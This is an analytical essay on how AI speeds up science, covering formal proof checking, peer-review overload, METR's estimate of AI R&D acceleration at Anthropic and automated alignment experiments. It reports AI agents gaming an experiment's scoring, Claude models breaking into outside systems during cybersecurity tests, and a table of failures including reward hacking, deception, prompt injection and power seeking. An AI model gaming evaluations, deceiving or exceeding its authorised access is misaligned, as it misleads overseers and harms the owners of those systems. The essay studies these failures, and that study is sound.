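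### Do fields have to wait for their founders to die?

The forum commenter believed that a field matures only after a younger generation has criticised its founders. The physicist Max Planck wrote, more bluntly, that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this idea on the life sciences in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019).

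Azoulay and colleagues began with 12,935 elite scientists and identified 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61. For each paper that one of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the five years before death, an algorithm picked out the articles on closely related subjects, whoever had written them. The team treated each cluster of articles as a subfield and matched the resulting 3,076 subfields, with about 76 articles each, to 31,142 subfields around similar scientists who had not died. They then compared how the flow of new articles changed in the two groups, which removes trends common to both, such as the general growth of publishing.

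After a star's death, former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield relative to the comparison group, while outsiders published 8.6 percent more. The co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the subfield's papers, so its total output grew by about 5 percent, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The extra papers were unusually influential. Outsiders published about 38 percent more papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent, but no more than before that ended up among the least cited. These outsiders came mainly from other fields, worked on the subfield's central questions and mostly did not build on the star's work.

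The stars had rarely blocked outsiders directly. Fewer than 1 percent of the stars who died sat on the panels that judge grant applications for the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist.

This supports part of the commenter's account, because a dominant figure does seem to hold back new approaches, including some of the best ones. It is weak evidence on whether a field needs 30 years to mature. The study counts papers and grants, not agreement, and many newcomers could leave a subfield more divided. Biomedical research was also already a mature science throughout the period, and Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences that are organised differently. They add that earlier studies found little evidence for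 a stronger version of Planck's claim, which is that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary ideas.

The timing even weakens the commenter's argument. Outsiders' papers increased within a few years of a death, which is too soon for universities to have trained a new generation. The people with different ideas were already working on something else. If young fields are similar, agreement depends on critics feeling free to speak, which could in principle take much less than 20 or 30 years.

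AI could help outsiders learn a subfield's literature quickly, but it does not make famous scientists less intimidating. It might even entrench them if scientists with too much to read fall back on the work they already know, as the production-progress paradox suggests.

### Sixteen years for the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on enormous computer calculations. A leading journal gave it to twelve referees, who reported after several years that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not check all of it. The journal published it in 2005.

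By then Hales had started a formal proof, in which a computer checks every step against the basic rules of logic. He and his collaborators finished in 2014, 16 years after the announcement. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) reports that the formal proof took about 20 work-years and has some 500,000 lines.

AI can now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. announced that its AI had formalised the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, about a week after it announced the 8-dimensional case. In September Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Hales reports that AI wrote 13 million lines for it in 11 days. Both proofs of VP ≠ VNP came with versions for Lean, the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, as Aaronson noted when the companies released them. Nobody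 had to spend years refereeing them line by line to check the reasoning.

The comparison with the Kepler conjecture somewhat exaggerates the gain. Many mathematicians had treated Hales's theorem as proved long before 2014, so the formal proof removed only a small remaining doubt. Hales's original proof was also exceptionally hard to referee. Even so, researchers may now learn within days whether a difficult argument is correct, which once took years.

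Some experts have started to accept results before reading them. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, by Yuen, discusses OpenAI's AI proof of a theorem about games whose players share entangled particles. Yuen, who had proved a weaker version in 2016, had no time to look at the new proof for a couple of days after it arrived, but presumed it was correct, noting that it supposedly came with a Lean version.

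### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they think it does. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, shows how easily they can get this wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Someone who carelessly copies this into Lean gets a false statement, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

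Misstating a theorem so that it becomes false is harmless, since nobody can prove it. Making the theorem too easy would be much worse, because the proof would pass and the result would look stronger than it was.

Checking a statement can take a lot of work. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, some of them for a set of exceptional groups, and Xena knows of nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. Of these, 290 came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard only that a paper had been "checked in Lean" could easily be misled.

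Experts can sometimes settle the meaning of a statement quickly. A committee of five reviewed OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer had verified the proof, but that OpenAI's theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the proof rests on. On November 3 Douglas and colleagues were still comparing the Lean definitions with the standard ones, and by November 25 they had finished.

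A few weeks is extremely fast compared with the review of the Kepler conjecture's proof, but reviewing this one result took five leading experts. If a committee like this spent three weeks on each of OpenAI's 722 papers, it would need more than 40 years. Most papers need much less scrutiny, but the committee is already short of time. Other researchers have sent it their own work on Yang–Mills theory, and it cannot promise to review every submission. The committee initially withheld OpenAI's remaining material while it checked, but after criticism it released all of it, marked as unassessed.

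### More papers than anyone can absorb

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the past two years. It listed 1,665 for the 2027 conference, although the organisers had limited each author to five. The programme committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to review even if every paper had only one reviewer. The final number of submissions may be lower, because the list dates from before a deadline that some authors may have missed.

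The organisers blame AI for much of the expected growth. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, people can now produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares. Submissions to other conferences have grown too. ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 papers for 2027, three times as many as a year earlier. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a general AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

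STOC has responded by making authors show that they understand their work. Its *Author Video Instructions* require a 20-to-30-minute video for every paper, in which a human author explains the main ideas on camera. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use, and every listed author must be human.

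The video rule lets the conference reject a correct and important theorem if none of its authors can explain it. This may delay some results, but people attend a conference to learn from one another, and they learn little from a speaker who cannot answer basic questions. The rule also adds to the load it is meant to control. At 20 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take 555 hours to watch, though STOC does not require reviewers to watch them.

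Thang Luong, who led Google DeepMind's work on a system for proving theorems, expects mathematicians to suffer from "proof indigestion" as AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. Luong proposes checking proofs automatically by combining formal languages such as Lean with ordinary mathematical prose. This would help show whether proofs are correct, but people would still have to understand them. Google DeepMind reports that Luong's colleague Alex Davies can imagine machines making the discoveries while mathematicians try to understand them and decide which questions to pursue next.

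Reviewers outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean. Shah (2026), in *Self-confessed Fabrications and Rise of TBDs*, found papers submitted to ICLR in which some results are labeled as placeholders to be replaced with real measurements. Shah lists 20 ICLR papers with such notes or with blanks where results should be, a tiny share of 60,000, and cannot tell whether AI wrote them. But reviewers have to catch every one, and fabricated numbers without a note would be much harder to spot.

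AI can help reviewers too, though its effect so far looks small. At ICML 2026, a machine learning conference with more than 24,000 papers, the organisers randomly banned some reviewers from using AI and allowed others limited help. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports almost no difference between the two groups in final decisions, scores or reviewers' confidence. However, 22.5 percent of the reviewers under the ban admitted in a later survey to using AI anyway, so the groups behaved more alike than the organisers intended.

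The eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues consulted expected a similar split between publishing results and absorbing them. They thought AI could greatly speed up writing, reviewing and publishing papers, but all eight expected slow uptake of new tools to hold research back. Although they were talking about tools, not theories, researchers have to learn either before they can build on it.

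The gains from faster checking could therefore disappear. In the invented field that took 35 years to mature, reaching agreement took 8.75 years. Suppose checking results, understanding them and judging their importance each took a third of that time, or about 2.9 years. If AI makes checking instant, the field saves 2.9 years. But if the increase in new papers also doubles the time researchers need to understand the results, reaching agreement still takes 8.75 years.

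### Which kind of agreement does alignment need?

Before developers rely on an alignment method, such as a test for whether a model is deceiving its users, they need good evidence that it works, but they do not always need to understand why it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they could do so safely because each new patient was much like the earlier ones.

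AI developers are in a worse position, because they will apply the method to new models that may differ greatly from the ones researchers tested it on. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (Channing and Ghosh, 2025) describes a neural network that learned to predict the paths of planets very accurately but inferred forces that were nothing like Newton's. Its accuracy on familiar orbits was no reason to trust it on unfamiliar ones. An alignment method that works for unknown reasons has the same weakness. Developers could still use it on a model they had tested directly, but they would need some understanding of why it works to rely on it for a much more capable successor.

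Alignment researchers have less need for their whole field to agree that a method is important, because one company can adopt a method that everybody else ignores. Wider agreement becomes necessary when regulators want to require a method or when rival companies need a common standard, and it also protects against a company that judges its own safety too generously. So alignment researchers may be able to produce something useful well before their field is mature in Kuhn's sense, and a base rate for full maturity would then overstate how long useful results will take.

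Machine-checked proof will help only with the parts of alignment that researchers can state formally. The Yang–Mills committee could compare OpenAI's definitions with those physicists and mathematicians already used, but alignment researchers still lack a standard definition of deception.

For now, a shared test is a more promising way to reach agreement sooner. Since 1994 biologists have held a regular competition called CASP, in which entrants predict the shapes of proteins that other scientists have measured but not yet published. Channing and Ghosh credit CASP with drawing a whole research community to the problem by stating it clearly and judging entries consistently. The problem still took 26 years to solve. But when AlphaFold won in 2020, biologists needed little debate about whether it worked, because they had already agreed on what would count as success.

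Alignment researchers could run a similar contest by training a hidden flaw into a model and testing which methods find it. AI agents could run such contests cheaply and often. The results would be harder to interpret than CASP's, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

### Would AI reviewers miss the mistakes of AI authors?

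If AI agents write more alignment research than people can read, other AI systems will probably review much of it. This can work well in mathematics. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a system that writes proofs with one that criticises them and sends the flaws back for correction. Google DeepMind reports that in February 2026 Aletheia solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a week, the best result in the First Proof challenge. AI review of whole papers is less reliable, and existing tools are easy to fool (Ananya, 2026, *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*).

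Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. Suppose that an AI reviewer misses one serious error in ten. If three reviewers miss errors independently, all three will miss the same one only

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

of the time, or once in a thousand. If they are copies of one model and always miss the same errors, the second and third add nothing, and one error in ten gets through. If half of the errors that each reviewer misses are ones that no copy could see, about one in twenty gets through however many copies look.

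An AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots if they are built on the same model. For example, an AI author might assume that the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning it really used. An AI reviewer trained on the same literature could easily make the same assumption and approve the paper. Lean is much less exposed to this problem because it applies fixed rules of logic, but it does not check whether an AI system chose the right statement to prove.

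Human reviewers also share blind spots, like the early electrical researchers who overlooked the bouncing chaff. Using models from different companies should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because those models learn from much of the same text.

Researchers can measure the problem by planting errors of the kind that AI authors tend to make and counting how often several AI reviewers miss the same ones. They can also have experts check a random sample of the papers that AI reviewers accepted. If the experts found no serious errors in 300 papers, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one accepted paper in a hundred contained a serious error they could recognise. The sample would not have to grow with the number of papers, so a small group of people could monitor a very large amount of AI research.

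## How much has AI sped up capabilities research?

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so capabilities research should be among the first fields to show what AI research assistance can do. The best evidence on its pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion covers only clearly specified tasks.

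### How METR measured the pace

METR staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

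METR included models that Anthropic had never released, which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these internal models make it hard to argue that there was only a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and no lasting change of pace. The public models alone could be read that way.

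The 1.9 is less precise than its 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 suggests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

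The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A company that had fallen behind would also seem to accelerate while it caught up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd proposed this explanation for an earlier jump in Anthropic's scores. The 1.4 figure may be more relevant to forecasts that use base rates, which describe whole fields rather than single companies.

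### What Anthropic redacted

METR based its conclusion on more than benchmarks, but most of the other evidence isn't public. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The removed material includes estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods are improving, details of its bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic's explanation was that this information could help other developers go faster.

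Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment. METR took no payment and kept control of its methods and conclusions, which is reassuring. But the redacted evidence is not conclusive. METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and Brinsa reports that the team was not unanimous.

Anthropic's figures were close to METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. In the private version of that report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

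AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate, and METR's figure of about 80 percent is a subjective guess. If the overall pace doubled, that guess implies that AI assistance alone would have raised it to 1.8 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 1). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. It thinks other factors mattered a good deal in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said the biggest was probably hiring.

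Better methods can also speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Human researchers could have produced much of that acceleration by finding a good idea.

### Eight times the code

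Other figures from Anthropic are much larger than 2. According to *When AI builds itself*, the typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. By October, staff answering informal polls said the best internal model made them 12 times as fast on average.

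These figures can all be roughly right, because they measure different things. Code is only one product of research. Researcher uplift is how many times more one researcher achieves with AI than without it, counting thinking, reading and meetings as well as code. The overall R&D speedup is how many times faster the whole field advances. It also depends on inputs that AI assistance does not multiply, such as computing power.

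Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what 8 times the code implies for researcher uplift. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does nothing for the other half of their work. Kwa first combined the two halves with the Cobb-Douglas function, which assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1:

researcher uplift = 8^½ × 1^½ = √8 ≈ 2.8.

The elasticity matters very little here, although it made a huge difference when AI multiplied cognitive work by a thousand. The table gives the results for three elasticities, assuming researchers divide their time as productively as possible.

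| Elasticity between code and other work | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 23 | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.9 |

When extra code is of little use without more planning and analysis, researchers spend less time coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have become 23 times as productive to yield 8 times the code. When code can easily replace other work, researchers spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough. These two effects nearly cancel. An elasticity of substitution close to zero is impossible, because researchers could then use the extra code only if other work increased to match, and they could at most double both.

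Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has proposed a rough formula for the next step:

overall R&D speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45.

AI assistance does not give researchers more chips, so the second factor is 1. An uplift of 2.8 then multiplies the overall pace by 2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

### Is the extra code worth anything?

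Kwa's calculation treats a line of code written by AI as equal to one written by a person, but AI models tend to write longer code for the same job. In an earlier METR experiment, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with the estimate ranging from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the 8-fold increase in code by 1.8 to correct for this gives a 4.4-fold increase, which implies an uplift of 2.1 and an overall speedup of 1.5.

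People also use AI to write code that they would never have written by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that removed nearly all of one class of errors at Anthropic, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But no one would have spent four years on those fixes, so they were worth much less than four years of an engineer's time. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that half of it might be nearly worthless. In that case, 8 times as much code contains only 8 ÷ (1.5 × 2) ≈ 2.7 times as much useful code, which gives an uplift of 1.6 and an overall speedup of only 1.3.

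Kwa replies that longer code can't explain most of the recent growth. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI wrote most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 and 8. The calculation also assumes that AI gives no help outside coding, which is surely too pessimistic. Kwa's best guess is an uplift of about 2.5, or an overall speedup of about 1.7 by Greenblatt's formula. Anthropic agrees that 8 almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

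### Cotra's reading

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reasons backward from METR's twofold estimate to the uplift that would produce it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve because companies use more training compute and because researchers find better methods, which get more out of the same compute. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search must more than double in speed for the total to double. Suppose that each source used to supply half of the growth. Then methods must improve three times as fast:

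½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2.

If methods previously accounted for two-thirds of the growth, improving them 2.5 times as fast would be enough to explain the speedup. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computing power to test new methods. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of the search grows with the square root of labour, so a search 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Finding ideas faster also uses up the easy ones faster, so Anthropic needs an ever larger uplift just to keep the doubled pace. Cotra guesses that the required uplift is now about 10 times.

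That is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported and far above Kwa's 2.8. The gap with Kwa is partly because Kwa used data from the spring and Cotra was writing about October. Most of the rest comes from Cotra's allowance for training compute. If Greenblatt's formula describes only the search for better methods, Kwa's uplift made that search 1.8 times as fast in the spring, but overall model improvement only about 1.4 or 1.5 times as fast.

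Cotra compares a labour uplift of 10 to putting researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people. On this reading, AI has already shortened the serial time research takes, which extra staff cannot do. But the figure of 10 is inferred from a benchmark trend through three uncertain steps. If we instead use METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 and assume that methods supplied half of past growth, the same reasoning makes the search for new methods 1.8 times as fast and gives a labour uplift of only about 3.2, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

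Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in that time. The extrapolation holds only if better models raise the uplift faster than the remaining ideas get harder, and the public evidence is not enough to tell whether they will. Anthropic has already hit one new bottleneck, because its engineers cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

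### Can researchers tell how much faster they are?

A trial METR ran in early 2025 gives reason to distrust people's reports of their own speed. Experienced open-source developers worked on tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. AI made them about 20 percent slower, but they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster.

The slowdown result is now out of date because the tools have improved greatly. When METR tried to repeat the trial, some developers expected so much from AI that they stayed away, and others held back the tasks on which they thought it would help most. In February, METR (2026) concluded that its new estimate of the speedup was probably too low for this reason. The second trial also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have put off some developers.

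METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately how much AI increased their speed and how much it increased the value of their work. The distinction is useful because finishing a minor task ten times as fast does not produce ten times the value. However, METR warned that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) also judged that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

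The poll in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain has the same weaknesses, and Anthropic itself expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI but a staff who did everything, including meetings, four times as fast. Redwood Research thought this very unlikely. Just before the Mythos announcement, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI had sped up research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic by a factor of about 1.6.

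These doubts were reasonable, but some of the sceptics seem to have overcorrected. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected an overall speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's estimate is well above that. Self-reports are a poor way to measure the speedup, but they correctly indicated a large change.

Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that, by the company's own account, its agents do about three days' work for every day a human researcher works. This figure measures the amount of work, much of which agents can do in parallel, so it does not mean that projects finish three or four times as fast. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also tracked how researchers spend their time, how much code they change, how many experiments they run and how the company's models score on its own version of the Epoch index. Following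 these measures over time can show where a gain is lost, for example if researchers run many more experiments but scores rise no faster.

### Does AI choose the right experiment?

People still make most of the important choices in capabilities research. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although researchers described "signs of life". AI mainly makes it easier to try things. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. But if people choose experiments no better than before, many of the extra ones will produce nothing useful.

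Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

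Anthropic chose those moments because the researcher had gone astray, so the result does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments in which the researcher's next step was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. If the two sets together represented all of a researcher's decisions, about 68 percent would have to be detours for Claude to win more than half. Claude also judged the suggestions, which could bias the results towards its own way of thinking.

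The rise from 51 to 64 percent in five months is still informative because each model took the same test. A model can also be useful without being better than the researcher on average. A second opinion that is right in most of the cases where the researcher is wrong could save weeks, provided the researcher can recognise when to follow it.

Anthropic argues that good judgment matters less than people think, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and major new ideas arrive years apart. If that is right, AI can speed up capabilities research a great deal before it learns to choose good problems. The argument would be much weaker in a young field that still lacks its basic concepts.

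### A favourable field for AI

Capabilities researchers run many of their experiments on computers, often on small models, so they rarely have to wait for cells to grow or telescopes to be built. They can also score many of the results automatically. AI agents can work on these outcome-gradable problems by trying one change after another and keeping whatever raises the score.

In one of Anthropic's routine tests, a model receives code that trains a small AI system and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing every correctness check. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and it is weak evidence of how much faster Anthropic can train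 a full-sized model. Still, this kind of work suits AI well, and few laboratory sciences offer problems that AI can attack so directly.

METR's finding is evidence against using the historical base rate without adjustment. The chip industry needed an 18-fold increase in research effort to keep its pace of progress steady, whereas Anthropic's has roughly doubled in about a year, without faster growth in training compute.

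But the doubling has lasted for only about a year, in one company, on tasks with clear answers. It also measures how fast test scores rise, not how fast a field matures. A company can raise its models' scores without anybody understanding why a method works or persuading a rival school of thought. For a field with slow experiments and no agreed score, a factor of 2 probably overestimates the speedup from the AI of 2026, though it may be too low for the AI of a few years later.

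## How much has AI sped up alignment research?

Like capabilities researchers, alignment researchers run most of their experiments on computers, but they have no agreed way to score their work as a whole. If a new model rarely deceives in a test, it may be honest or it may have recognised that it was being tested. AI has made alignment research much faster where a reliable score exists, but there is far less evidence that it has helped elsewhere.

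### The four bottlenecks in alignment research

AI has helped alignment researchers test and inspect models, because much of that work is reading. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and it needed to know how often this had happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, in which AI agents found three incidents but missed some relevant transcripts, including one that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A person working 2,000 hours a year would have needed about 77 years to review the 9.2 million transcripts at a minute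 each.

In most experiments, researchers train a model in a particular way and measure whether its behaviour improves. A training run on a small model can take less than two hours, so a team can try hundreds of ideas in a week. Some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked on a task for days, and experiments on those will be much slower.

Insight in alignment research largely means knowing what to measure, for example what should count as deception. METR (2026) saw a weakness of this kind when it tested Claude Mythos 5 in June. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. This evidence comes from a single task, and Anthropic has since released newer models.

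Agreement means accepting that a model is safe enough to use. A company's own staff have to agree, and so do outside evaluators if their opinion is to matter.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research by themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem called weak-to-strong supervision. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than they are, and researchers can study a version of this problem now by having a weak model teach a stronger one. In the worst case, the stronger model only learns to imitate the weak model, mistakes included. Ideally, it works out the intended task from the weak model's flawed answers and ends up performing much better than the weak model.

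Wen and colleagues scored each method by the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best score − teacher's score)

The student's best score is its score after learning from correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right and the student's best score is 80 percent. A student that gets 64.6 percent right after learning from the teacher has recovered 0.23 of the 20-point gap, and one that gets 79.4 percent right has recovered 0.97 of it.

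The models had to judge which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The teacher had half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the student had four billion. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best of these recovered 0.23 of the gap. The nine agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 0.97 of it. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

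Nobody told the nine agents how to proceed. Each proposed ideas, wrote code and trained models in its own workspace, and all of them shared their results on a forum. One of their methods kept only the half of the teacher's answers that best fitted how the student already grouped the examples internally, and it recovered 0.75 of the gap. Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful approaches to fail. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with those ideas themselves.

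The rise from 0.23 to 0.97 can't be converted into a speedup, because nobody knows how long people would have needed to reach 0.97. The two researchers were also tuning known methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

The 0.97 is also somewhat inflated. The agents could submit as many answers for scoring as they liked, so they partly adapted their methods to the test. They also tried to game the scoring in ways that no researcher had predicted, and Anthropic disqualified those entries. Results on new tasks are a better guide. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics problems and 0.47 on programming problems. The programming result was about twice that of the best human-tuned method. The agents' second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

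Wen and colleagues then tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They tested only one method, once, and it had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment, not 0.97. The method depends on which replies the stronger model itself rates as better, and the researchers suspect that their way of obtaining those ratings was too crude. They also accept that the agents tend to find tricks that suit particular models and data. Alignment research is useful to a developer when it produces methods that work on the models people use, and the April experiment did not produce one.

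### Ten alignment failures in 48 hours

Anthropic's second study, published in August, made it harder for agents to succeed with such tricks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents powered by Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, one kind at a time. Four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training the small model with each method for about 30 minutes on one chip. The rules barred them from having the small model copy answers from Claude or any other stronger model, and disqualified any method that made the small model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

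Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the agents had closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which rewards methods that work on all the benchmarks and gives zero to any method that achieves nothing on one of them. Closing 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 20 percent on another gives √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, or 40 percent, whereas an ordinary average would give 50 percent.

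| Failure | What the model does | Safety gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it privately "knows" are false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes | 60% |
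| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to the user's mistaken beliefs | 26% |

These methods transferred much better than April's. For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. The methods also did better in almost every test with Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI system holds long, adversarial conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. In a separate run, 12 agents spent a week reducing all ten failures at once in a 72-billion-parameter model.

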